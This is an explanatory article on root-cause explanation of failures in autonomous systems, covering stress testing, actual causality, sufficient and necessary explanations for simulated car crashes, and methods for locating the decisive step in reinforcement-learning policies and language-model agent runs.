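# Root-Cause Explanation of Failures in Autonomous Systems, and Its Use in Debugging and Trust

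## What is a failure trajectory, and what counts as its root cause?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions while it works. Examples include self-driving cars, software that gives pilots instructions for avoiding other aircraft, and language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task step by step by running commands, editing files or using websites. Engineers test these systems before release, often in simulation, and collect recordings of runs that went wrong. Root-cause explanation means finding out why such a run went wrong, well enough that someone can change the system or decide how far to rely on it.

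Engineers count this work as part of validation, which means checking that a system fulfils its purpose in the conditions where people will use it. Verification is narrower and means proving that a system meets its stated requirements. *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), an MIT Press textbook, treats explainability as one part of validation. Its Penguin Random House catalogue entry lists explainability alongside finding failures, estimating their probability, calculating which states a system can reach, and monitoring a system in service.

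### The parts of a failed run

Much of the vocabulary comes from work on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls something physical. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions. The *system under test* is the thing whose behaviour is in question, such as a car and its driving software. The *environment* is whatever the system acts in, including the road, the weather and other drivers. A *disturbance* is anything in the environment that varies by chance and that a tester can set in simulation, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, observations and actions in one run of the system, from start to finish.

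A *requirement* is a condition that each trajectory either satisfies or violates, and a trajectory that violates it is a *failure trajectory*. For two aircraft, the requirement might be that they never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A requirement can also be about completing a task, for example that a vehicle comes within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds. For a coding agent, the environment is a code repository, and the requirement might be that the agent's patch resolves the reported bug.

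*Falsification* is the search for a failure trajectory. If x is a sequence of disturbances, f(x) the resulting trajectory and ψ the requirement, falsification means finding any x for which f(x) violates ψ. Anthony Corso, who co-wrote the survey, compares it in an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, to a video game played in reverse, where the player wins by crashing. The search requires a simulator but no knowledge of the system's internal workings. A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists, though it raises confidence the longer it runs.

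Some failures are easy to find but reveal little about the driving software. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely failure. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) write the problem as maximising P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E, where each s is a state of the simulation, each a is a disturbance, and E is the failure set, the states that count as a failure. They use reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms that improve by trial and error on a numerical reward. At every time step the algorithm picks a disturbance and receives a higher reward for a more probable one. The reward is usually the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, because logarithms add where probabilities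 multiply, so the total over a run tracks the probability of the whole trajectory. A run that reaches the time limit without a failure incurs a very large penalty, so even an improbable failure scores better than none.

Falsification gives the engineer a disturbance for every time step and a recording of the collision, but no reason for it. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that such disturbance sequences are often too high-dimensional for a person to interpret. They search instead for a short logical description such that any disturbances fitting it make the car fail. This is an improvement, but the description covers only the environment. An engineer can see what the other driver did, but must still work out what to change in the car. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems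 with Actual Causality*, therefore treat explanation as a separate step that begins after falsification finds a crash.

### What it means for something to cause a crash

A car is travelling at 20 m/s when an obstacle comes into view 60 m ahead. The car takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before braking and 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m while braking, so it stops after 50 m, with 10 m to spare. If a sensor fault delays detection by 1 s, the car travels a further 20 m at 20 m/s before reacting. It now needs 70 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s, 3.5 s after the obstacle came into view.

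Lawyers test for causation by asking whether the victim would have suffered the same harm but for the defendant's action (*Causation in the Law*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If not, the action is a *but-for cause* of the harm. The sensor fault is a but-for cause of the crash because the car would have stopped at 50 m without it.

To answer the question, an engineer makes an *intervention*. She sets one thing in the run to a different value, leaves the rest alone and lets the run play out again. The new run is a *counterfactual*. Philosophers use that word for a sentence, such as "If Suzy hadn't thrown the rock, then the bottle wouldn't have shattered" (Collins, *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*), but here it means the run that shows whether such a sentence is true. An intervention leaves everything before it unchanged. If the engineer changes a failed sensor to a working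 one, she does not infer that a mechanic must have serviced the car last week and would have noticed the worn brake pads, so that the brakes would have been better too. David Lewis, whose 1973 theory set off most of the modern debate, excluded this backward reasoning, and so does the ordinary practice of re-running a simulation from a fixed point.

The trouble is that the sensor is not the only thing that passes the test.

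| Run | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m | Stops |
| Detection 1 s late | 30 m | 40 m | 70 m | Hits the obstacle |
| Detection 1 s late, braking at 8 m/s² | 30 m | 25 m | 55 m | Stops |
| Detection 1 s late, speed 18 m/s | 27 m | 32.4 m | 59.4 m | Stops, barely |

Even with the faulty sensor, the car would avoid the crash if it had stronger brakes, drove slightly slower or, trivially, had no obstacle in its path. A quicker reaction would not really help, because even with no reaction time the car would stop at exactly 60 m, against the obstacle.

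The but-for test also misses some things that plainly are causes. In cases of *overdetermination*, two things are each enough to bring about the outcome. The stock example is two arsonists who drop matches in the same forest. Either match would have burned it down, so neither is a but-for cause, yet Anglo-American courts hold each arsonist liable. The same can happen with the car if the sensor is late and the road is wet, so that it can brake at only 3 m/s². The car still needs about 77 m to stop if only the sensor is repaired, and 70 m if only the road is dry. It crashes in both cases, so an engineer who changes one thing at a time will clear both the sensor and the road.

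The other is *preemption*, where one cause produces an effect that a second cause would otherwise have produced. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) discusses at length, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where it had stood. Suzy broke the bottle, yet it would have broken without her throw. The case of the car with the late sensor has the same structure if there is a second obstacle 65 m from the car, just behind the one at 60 m. Without the nearer obstacle, the car would have hit the farther one at about 7 m/s. "A collision" happens either way, so under the but-for test the obstacle that the car actually hit does not count as a cause.

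One remedy is to describe the outcome more narrowly, as a crash into a particular obstacle. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated car, giving each obstacle its own failure code. Lewis was wary of doing this in every case, because if every detail of how and when a death occurred belongs to the event, a dinner that slows down a poison becomes a cause of the death. The analyst therefore has to decide how finely to describe the failure before looking for its causes, and that decision can change which causes are found.

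Chance complicates the test further, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. A second run can therefore succeed even if nobody has changed anything. Lewis revised the test for such cases by asking whether the effect would have been much less probable without the cause. To apply this version, an engineer has to run the system many times with and without the suspected cause and compare the failure rates.

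### Four things that people call the root cause

Four people could each name a different root cause for the car's crash and all be right, because they would be answering different questions.

A tester might name the obstacle as the cause. It is the trigger, the thing in the scene that set off the failure. What counts as part of the scene depends partly on how the tester built the simulation. In Koren and colleagues' pedestrian-crossing example, the search algorithm controls both the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. In such a simulation, a late detection is a disturbance, like a pedestrian's change of direction, but the manufacturer would call the late detection a defect in the car.

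Someone who studies the recording might point to the moment when the crash became unavoidable. The car needs 40 m to brake, so it must start braking by the time it has travelled 20 m after the obstacle comes into view, which takes one second. At that instant the faulty sensor has only just registered the obstacle and the brakes will not act for another half second, so the crash is already certain two and a half seconds before it happens. With the stronger brakes the last chance would come at 1.75 s, so the decisive moment also depends on the rest of the car. In language-model agents, the gap between the decisive step and the end of the run can be much longer. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) covers 47 runs of coding agents in which the decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through, so someone who read only the end of the log would usually miss it. Four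 of the agents had lost the task within their first five steps. Most of the runs showed some explicit sign of failure after the agent's first edit, but seven did not, and those usually ended with a patch that failed to fix the bug.

A mechanic would name the sensor as the root cause, since it is the component that failed. This is probably what most people mean by a root cause, and it is the most natural answer when only one part has broken.

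The fourth answer is an earlier choice about design or training. Someone set a speed of 20 m/s for a car that sees 60 m ahead and brakes at 5 m/s². That leaves 10 m of slack, which the car covers in half a second, so any detection more than half a second late would have ended in a collision, whatever caused the delay. In a system that learned its behaviour, the corresponding choice might be to train it without examples of late detection.

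Real investigations move between these levels. Boeing's Starliner spacecraft had thruster failures and propulsion problems on both uncrewed test flights and again with astronauts aboard. In Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, faults earlier inquiries for having "stopped short of the proximate or the direct cause". The later independent investigation named three root causes, and the first was that NASA had been too hands-off in managing Boeing to know the spacecraft's systems as well as certification required. An administrator can do much more with that finding than a thruster engineer can.

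### Why "the" root cause depends on who can change what

Whether something is a but-for cause of a failure is a matter of fact. For example, anyone with the simulator can check whether the car stops when it brakes at 8 m/s². But calling one of several but-for causes the root cause involves a choice. Lewis thought that all of them are equally causes and that people mention whichever is relevant to the conversation. Other philosophers think this selection is part of causation itself. Their usual example is a gardener who fails to water some flowers, which die. The Queen did not water them either, and the flowers would have lived if she had, but people blame the gardener because watering them was his job.

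By that standard the sensor is the root cause, since it departed from its specification and the brakes did not. This is a sensible default, but it can mislead a designer. A new sensor removes one source of late detection, while brakes that reach 8 m/s² let the car stop in time whenever detection is up to 1.25 s late, whether because of a faulty sensor, fog or dirt on the lens. If the brake supplier will not alter the brakes, the designer may have to lower the speed instead. A road authority cannot change the sensor or the brakes but can clear the road. For each of them, "the" root cause is the but-for cause they can change, preferably the one whose change also prevents the most other failures.

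Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that adaptive stress testing tends to find scenarios in which the failure was unavoidable, and to find the same types of failure repeatedly. An unavoidable crash has a trigger and perhaps a decisive moment, but the designer has nothing in the car to repair.

### Who asks for an explanation

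Engineers ask why a system failed because they want to change it, but they have more than one purpose. Yaacov and colleagues distinguish reproducing a failure from avoiding it, and define a formal "sufficient" explanation for reproducing it and a "necessary" one for avoiding it. Engineers also need to know whether a crash was an isolated event or one of many similar failures. Mykel Kochenderfer, the textbook's first author, told Stanford HAI that correctly identifying a system's failure modes requires a statistically significant collection of failures. Even a perfect explanation of one crash may therefore leave an engineer unsure what to fix first.

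A passenger wants to know whether to keep her hands near the wheel on a rainy night, and the braking coefficient doesn't help her decide. An explanation helps her if it leaves her with justified trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the car is in that situation.

Regulators and courts have to decide whether a system may operate and who is responsible for the harm when it fails. The Stanford AI Lab expects outside organisations to run their own failure searches for regulatory purposes. Whether regulators should also demand explanations is disputed. *Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) argues that current rules focus too much on explainability, and that validation, which it defines as ensuring that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust, is more practical and scales better. The paper presents the two as alternatives, whereas the textbook treats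 explainability as part of validation. The paper's argument is strong for the decision to license a car, since a measured failure rate bears on that decision more directly than any explanation of a single crash. The argument is weaker when a manufacturer says it has replaced the sensor after a crash. The old failure rate no longer applies to the repaired car, and whether the next late detection will end the same way depends on the half second of slack, which the new sensor has not changed.

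## Which features of the scene caused the failure?

An engineer can find the pair of causes that the but-for test misses by repairing the late sensor and drying the wet road in the same run. *Actual causality*, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory for explaining particular past events, allows interventions on several factors at once. Statistical work on causes usually estimates how often one kind of event leads to another, which is useful for prediction but of little help in explaining a single rare crash.

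Elimelech and colleagues were the first to apply actual causality to failures of this kind. Their example is a simulated car on a track with round obstacles. The car scans the track ahead with a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and a neural network turns the scans into steering and acceleration. As in falsification, the engineer can treat the network as a black box.

### A switch for every obstacle

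Each obstacle gets a variable that equals 1 if the obstacle is where it was in the crash and 0 if the engineer has removed it. Together these variables form a mask over the scene. Another variable, O, equals 1 if the same crash happens again and 0 if it doesn't. To find O for a given mask, the engineer builds that scene and runs the car in it. With 15 obstacles there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible scenes, from the original crash scene, u₁, to the empty track, u₀.

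Such masks come from research on image classifiers, where an analyst blacks out pixels to find a small part of a picture that still produces the same label. Elimelech and colleagues show that the method can give wrong explanations when applied unchanged to a system that acts over time.

Any pixel in a picture can be black, but a track must have some shape and width. The obstacles' positions also depend on the track, so bending it would move them all. Elimelech and colleagues therefore distinguish *elements*, which are optional and local, from *parameters*, which affect the whole run, and they hold the parameters constant. Each explanation then applies only to a crash on that particular track. The method could never name the wet road as a cause, because it weakens the brakes everywhere and so would be a parameter.

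A classifier also receives the whole image at once, whereas a car observes its surroundings gradually. If the car crashes early, the obstacles near the finish had nothing to do with the crash, but a naive search can still include them in the explanation. The explanation should therefore include only obstacles that the car observed. The unseen ones must stay in the scene during the search, because the car may reach them in a changed run.

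The last difficulty is deciding which outcomes count as the same. Comparing only pass or fail is too coarse because it treats different crashes as the same. In one published run, for example, the car still crashes after the engineer removes an obstacle, but in a different place. Comparing full trajectories is too detailed, since the slightest change to the scene alters the trajectory and no two crashes would count as the same. Elimelech and colleagues let the user choose a grouping in between, such as one type of failure for each obstacle the car might hit.

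This grouping is better for reproducing a failure than for avoiding one, because O drops to 0 both when the car finishes safely and when it swerves and hits something else. An engineer who wants a safe run therefore has to check the new trajectory as well as O.

### Reproducing the crash and avoiding it

A set S of obstacles is a *sufficient explanation* if it meets two conditions:

- (M, u₀) ⊨ [S ← 1](O = 1). In the causal model M, putting the obstacles in S back on the empty track reproduces the crash.
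- No strict subset of S does the same.

Yaacov and colleagues add the *necessary explanation*, which starts from the full scene. With removal as the only intervention, a set N qualifies under these conditions:

- (M, u₁) ⊨ [N ← 0](O = 0). Taking the obstacles in N out of the crash scene averts the crash.
- No strict subset of N does the same.

In their worked example, the crash is overdetermined, like the forest fire with two arsonists. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause it, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. An engineer who has found only the first set might remove obstacle 3 and expect a safe run, but the car still crashes because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing both 1 and 3 averts the crash.

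The crash requires at least one of obstacles 1 and 3 to remain, but neither is necessary by itself, so the word "necessary" can mislead here. The example also doesn't show whether the crash would still happen without obstacle 5. That obstacle is in both of the sufficient sets given, but there may be other sufficient sets without it.

An engineer can collect more crashes of the same type by keeping the obstacles of a sufficient explanation in place and varying everything else, and she can avoid the failure by changing the obstacles in a necessary explanation. Removing the obstacle that the car hit always averts that particular crash, but Yaacov and colleagues rightly call this uninteresting.

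Software testers have long worked on a problem similar to finding a sufficient explanation. *Delta debugging*, a method by Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt, cuts a failing input into pieces, re-runs the program on smaller and smaller selections, and keeps any selection that still fails. The result is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any single element makes the failure disappear (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026, *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*). A sufficient explanation is stricter, because the failure must also disappear when any two or more elements are removed together. The difference matters when obstacles interact, since a car might avoid the crash if either of two obstacles is removed but still crash if both are.

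Interaction between obstacles also means that a "sufficient" set does not always reproduce the failure. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, give a scene whose only sufficient explanation is obstacles 7, 8 and 9, which cause the crash on an otherwise empty track. But removing either obstacle 0 or obstacle 5 from the full scene prevents the crash, even though 7, 8 and 9 are still there, presumably because the other obstacles steer the car onto a different path. A tester who keeps the three obstacles and varies the rest therefore has to run each new scene to check whether the car still crashes.

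*Bug2Scenario* (2026) takes a failed test of driving software and generates variants that should fail for the same reason. It starts from the failed scene, the recording and any available evidence of the root cause, and it checks each variant against the original failure. If the original failure was a collision, a variant in which the car gets stuck does not count. A variant with the same symptom counts only if its recording also fits the original root cause.

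### Searching for the obstacles to remove

Finding an exact explanation is intractable in large scenes, because the number of candidate sets doubles with each obstacle. The published algorithms shorten the search by first ranking obstacles by their *degree of responsibility*, which is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains the obstacle. If removing one obstacle is enough to avert the crash, its responsibility is 1. Obstacles 1 and 3 in the worked example each have responsibility 1/2, because removing both averts the crash, but removing either alone does not. An obstacle that belongs to no necessary explanation has responsibility 0.

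Exact responsibilities are as hard to compute as the explanations, so Yaacov and colleagues estimate them from a sample. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the crash scene and list the obstacles that the car observed and that someone could move.
2. Remove random selections of these obstacles, 50 selections in the main tests, and run the car in each resulting scene.
3. Keep the selections whose removal changed the outcome, and discard any that contains a smaller successful one.
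4. Score each obstacle as 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining selection that contains it.
5. Remove the top-ranked obstacle from the original scene, then the top two, then the top three, until the outcome changes.
6. Try subsets of the removed group, to put back obstacles that made no difference.

If the car can drive an empty track without crashing, which is reasonable to assume for most tracks, the search always returns an answer, because in the worst case step 5 ends with an empty track. A poor ranking makes the search slower but can't make it fail. The guarantee is weaker if some obstacles have to stay, because the car may still hit one of them, such as an obstacle in the middle of the road, after the engineer has removed all the others.

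Step 6 can account for most of the runs. Elimelech and colleagues tested a similar algorithm for sufficient explanations on 32 crashes. In scenes with 12 obstacles and a ranking based on 100 sampled runs, the search typically had to put back nine obstacles before the crash recurred. Checking all 2⁹ = 512 subsets of those nine brought the search to 521 runs, or 621 with the sampling. With 200 samples the ranking was better and seven obstacles were enough, so the total fell to 335, compared with 1,024 for exhaustive search. In scenes with 15 obstacles, 100 samples were too few, and the algorithm needed more runs (1,261) than exhaustive search (1,152).

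Yaacov and colleagues tested their search for necessary explanations in two driving simulators, LiteRacer and MetaDrive. They used 15 kinds of track and 100 crashes on each, with 15 to 19 obstacles, all of which the car had observed. The algorithm could not remove the obstacle that the car hit. Exhaustive search tried all single obstacles, then all pairs, then all triples, and stopped at the first set that explained the crash.

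The ranked search needed fewer runs in every setting, but the saving varied widely. On a short, narrow, winding LiteRacer track with 15 obstacles, the count fell from 442 to 161. On MetaDrive's curved track with 19 obstacles, it fell only from 340 to 324. The search itself took 274 of those 324 runs, and the 50 spent on sampling offset most of the saving. On the same LiteRacer track with 19 obstacles, even the ranked search needed 2,076 runs, which is practical in a light simulator but would be very slow in one that takes minutes per run.

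### When the same scene gives different outcomes

All these counts assume that one run per scene is enough. Elimelech and colleagues explicitly assume that only changes to the environment can make two runs differ. Not every simulator meets this condition. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, repeated benchmark scenarios in two popular driving simulators. In CARLA, 31.3% of the scenarios were potentially *flaky*, meaning that the same test could give different results. They found no flaky scenarios in MetaDrive, which makes it a sound but favourable choice for testing explanation algorithms.

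In a flaky simulator, an engineer may remove a harmless obstacle, see the car get through by luck and wrongly conclude that the obstacle caused the failure. Valle and colleagues therefore replace the single run with repeated runs, group the resulting failures by type and test statistically whether a reduced scene still fails in the way the original did. If every scene needed ten runs, the 161 runs in the LiteRacer example would become 1,610, so faster versions of their method accept a reduction provisionally and undo it if a later statistical check rejects it.

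They tried the method on an industrial lift-dispatching system, a small wheeled robot and a robot arm controlled by a model that turns images and instructions into movements. In many cases the shortened tests reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. They say this is because cutting irrelevant parts of a run also removes chance events that could have changed its course. If the same holds for driving scenes, a sufficient explanation would be a better test case than the scene it came from, besides being easier to read.

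### From an explanation to a passing scene

A necessary explanation identifies a set of obstacles but not where to put them. To get a concrete counterfactual, Yaacov and colleagues use a third of their simulation runs to find necessary explanations. With the remaining runs, they pick one of these sets at random, randomly shift its obstacles, and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. A good counterfactual avoids the original failure and differs as little as possible from the failed scene.

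They compared this procedure with DeCaF, which Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) describe in *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*. DeCaF instead trains a model on past runs to predict which inputs pass, uses it to propose changes to a failing input, and replays each proposal in the simulator. The inputs are signals that vary over time, and the simulated systems are built with Simulink, a widely used engineering tool. One of these systems is a car's automatic transmission, whose engine speed must not exceed 4,750 revolutions per minute. DeCaF repaired a failing test by changing the throttle signal at two points and the brake signal at one. It then derived a readable rule for staying safe, which included keeping the throttle at or below 54.5 for the first seven seconds. Across three Simulink systems, the best version of DeCaF found a working change for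 82% of failing inputs on average.

Ghazal and colleagues also use the words "necessity" and "sufficiency", but apply them to the repair. Their necessity score is high if undoing part of the repair brings the failure back. Their sufficiency score is high if the system still passes when the parts of the input that the repair left alone take random values. Neither score measures what was enough to cause the original failure.

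On LiteRacer, both the necessary-explanation method and plain random search avoided the original failure every time, and DeCaF did in most cases. The MetaDrive scenes were harder. The table shows how many crashes each method averted out of 100 on each track, with a budget of 100 runs per crash.

| MetaDrive track | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 87 | 59 | 74 |
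| Straight | 74 | 27 | 38 |
| Mixed | 80 | 54 | 60 |

Necessary explanations clearly help here. The comparison is less informative about DeCaF, which did worse than random search on all three tracks. A hundred runs may be too few to learn how a car behaves among up to 19 obstacles, whereas the transmission example has only ten adjustable input values.

The distances are stronger evidence because they cover only crashes that all three methods averted. With 400 runs per crash, the counterfactuals from necessary explanations were closest to the original scene in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and obstacle count. On the short, narrow, winding track with 15 obstacles, their average distance was 0.25, compared with 0.38 for DeCaF and 0.58 for random search. This is expected from a method that leaves most of the obstacles in place. With fewer runs per crash, DeCaF came about as close, at least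 in the scenes with 19 obstacles.

### Moving an obstacle instead of removing it

The ranking is crude because the yes/no mask does not distinguish a nudge from a removal. In the scene with obstacles 7, 8 and 9, removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 averts the crash, so all five have responsibility 1. The ranking therefore does not place 7, 8 and 9 ahead of 0 and 5 in the search.

Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues let the obstacles move and take the size of the movement into account. Their *distance-weighted* responsibility is 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the original scene and the nearest changed scene in which moving that obstacle, perhaps along with others, averts the crash. The change must also be minimal, so an obstacle gets no credit for moving along with others that would have averted the crash more cheaply without it. They estimated d from 200 random changes:

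| Obstacle | Responsibility by removal | Distance-weighted responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 |

The three obstacles in the sufficient explanation now rank highest. Obstacle 8's score of 0.90 corresponds to a distance of about 0.11, and obstacle 0's score of 0.36 to about 1.8, so a small shift of obstacle 8 has the same effect as a much larger change involving obstacle 0. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues present the older measure as a special case in which d counts the changed obstacles. The match is not exact, since their formula then gives 1/2 where the older one gives 1, and 1/3 where it gives 1/2, but both rank the obstacles in the same order.

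In tests on the same two simulators, with 10 to 14 obstacles, the new ranking consistently led to a sufficient explanation in fewer runs than the old one. It was also better at finding several explanations of one crash. The score for this was the share of all sufficient explanations contained in the obstacles up to each position in the ranking, averaged over all positions. On the short, narrow, winding track with 12 obstacles, the old ranking scored 0.10 and the new one 0.45. On MetaDrive's straight track with 10 obstacles, both scored 0.41.

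The explanation is still a set of obstacles in their original places, but the search is faster, and engineers can see from the ranking which obstacle was closest to being harmless. The ranking can change depending on the measure of distance, which the user has to choose.

### Reacting traffic and an unexplained controller

The mask model assumes that each element of the scene is causally independent of the others. This is true of stationary round obstacles such as bollards, but not of traffic. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) describes how one vehicle can delay another vehicle's arrival at the car under test. If an engineer deletes the first vehicle, the second arrives earlier, so she has changed two things while meaning to change one. A vehicle that never comes near the car under test may therefore belong in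 the explanation.

A warehouse manager can act on a necessary explanation directly, by moving the shelving that her robots keep hitting. A car's manufacturer usually can't, because, as Shaw and colleagues point out, removing the triggers lets the car pass the scene but doesn't repair the driving system. The manufacturer can still compare what the software did in two nearly identical runs, only one of which ends in a crash. Other methods alter the scene and the software together.

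In the worked example, the engineer knows that obstacles 5 and 6, together with either 1 or 3, cause the crash. The network may have misestimated the gap between them, or it may have estimated the gap correctly but steered too late. These faults need different repairs, and the set of obstacles doesn't show which one occurred.

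## At which moment did a learned policy go wrong?

The recording of a crash also contains every action the network chose, so an engineer can search it for the moment when the network chose badly. Such a network is a *policy*, a rule that maps the current state, or what the sensors detect of it, to an action. Developers often train policies by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that adaptive stress testing also uses to find failures. A driving policy might receive a small reward for each metre of progress and a large penalty for a collision. Developers don't write code that specifies when to brake, so the engineer has no such code to inspect.

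### The crash comes after the mistake

The mistake that leads to a collision rarely happens in the last frame before it, because by then no action would have helped. In the example of the late sensor, the crash was certain two and a half seconds before it happened. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) defines a state as *irrecoverable* if it is not yet a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes a chain of states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ in which only sₙ is unsafe, but an agent that enters s₁ can no longer avoid sₙ. A safety monitor would flag the move into sₙ, although the mistake was the action that led to s₁.

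When a formal verifier finds that a policy violates a requirement, *VESPA* (2026) traces the violation back to earlier states and repairs the policy there. The number of steps it goes back depends on the requirement. If the requirement is to reach a goal, the failure shows only when time runs out, and the error may lie at any earlier step.

### The gap between good and bad actions

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms learn a *value function* alongside the policy. Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, and V(s) estimates the total if it follows the policy from the start. The classic score for the importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

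I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

On a motorway this gap is large almost everywhere, since a car can always swerve into the barrier. A variant, the lazy gap, subtracts the average action value instead of the lowest, so one terrible action has less effect.

Both scores take little compute because they need no new runs, but they can miss the steps where the policy fails. Suppose that braking is worth 10 and holding speed is worth −100, because the car ahead has stopped. If the network wrongly estimates the value of holding speed as 11, the policy holds speed and crashes. The true gap between the two actions is 110, but the estimated gap is 1, so the step that causes the crash gets a low importance score.

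Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, found another weakness in the classic score when they used it to rank whole runs. They averaged the gap over each run's steps and picked the five highest-scoring runs from an agent's training history. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, these five had an average reward of 117, and all lasted until the 1,000-step limit. When they multiplied each gap by a measure of closeness to the goal, based on V(s), the new top five had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps on average. In Acrobot, a simpler task, the improvement was slight, from 70.0 steps to 68.8.

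They also took the best run picked by each score, forbade the recorded action at one state at a time, and let the policy continue from there. In both tasks, some of these changes improved the run picked by the classic score, while every change to the run picked by the new score made the result worse. A high average gap therefore shows that a lot was at stake during a run, not that the agent chose well. However, the new score is meant to pick out good runs and would need adapting to explain failures, because it measures closeness to the goal relative to the value of the final state, and a failed run ends in a crash.

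### Forcing a different action

An engineer who has a simulator can test an action by replacing it and comparing the outcomes. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, did this for an agent driving on a simulated highway. At each state, they forced the agent to take its second-best action and then let it follow its policy, for a total of seven steps. The state's score is |V(p) − V(q)|, where V is the agent's own value function and p and q are the states it reached after seven steps without and with the forced action. The method still relies on V, but only to judge where each path ended. Because the score is an absolute value, it doesn't show which path was better.

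A single changed action may make little difference if the policy corrects it at the next step. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the user hold a changed action over an interval. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the *criticality* of a moment as the expected loss of reward when n random actions replace the policy's own. It uses random actions because the policy may not detect its own failings. It then uses criticality to derive a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can take before the chance of a serious loss reaches 5%. *ACTER* (2024) searches for changed action sequences that would have prevented the failure, but in its user study these did not help people diagnose failures better than simpler explanations did.

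### Steps that fail only together

Changing one step at a time has the same weakness as the but-for test. If a run fails only when two steps both go wrong, correcting either one rescues it, and each looks fully responsible. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players, gives each of the T steps in a run a share:

φₜ = Σ_S [ |S|! (T − |S| − 1)! / T! ] × [ v(S ∪ {t}) − v(S) ]

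The sum covers every set S of other steps. In the version that *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies to language-model agents, v(S) is the probability of failure when the agent repeats its recorded actions at the steps in S and chooses again at all the others.

Shah checked the method on an artificial run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The published total implies that a fresh choice goes wrong with probability 0.3. The probability of failure is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if the agent chooses again at both steps, 0.3 if it chooses again at only one, and 1 if it keeps both mistakes. Each step's share of the increase is ½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455. Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for a third step that had no effect. Measuring each step by redoing only that choice would credit each with 0.7, or 1.4 in total, although the two mistakes together raised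 the probability of failure by only 0.91.

The exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of steps, and a run of 100 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ sets, or about 10³⁰. Shah samples random orderings of the steps within a fixed budget, which makes the estimates noisier. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) applies Shapley values to the features of a state instead of to time steps. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) describes the amount of computation as an obstacle even for features, and proposes an approximation. Feature scores can show that the distance to the next car lowered the expected reward, but not when the policy made its mistake.

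### StateMask

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, avoid testing every set of steps by training a second network to find the steps that don't matter. They need no access to the policy's weights or value function, only to its observations and actions. At each step the second network, the mask, looks at the state and outputs m = 0 or m = 1:

- If m = 0, the agent takes the action that its policy chose.
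- If m = 1, the agent takes a random different action.

The mask has to replace actions without changing the agent's results. If η is the expected total reward, π̄ the original policy and π the policy with the mask applied, the objective is:

minimise |η(π) − η(π̄)|, subject to E[m] ≥ c

Without the constraint, the mask could succeed by never replacing the agent's actions. The constant c sets the minimum share of steps at which the mask must replace the action. The importance of a state is the probability that the mask does not replace the agent's action there.

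To train the mask, Cheng and colleagues derive a substitute objective under which the difference between the masked agent's reward and the original agent's should shrink with each update. They point out that the more obvious method, raising the masked agent's reward when it is below the original's and lowering it when it is above, can swing back and forth without settling.

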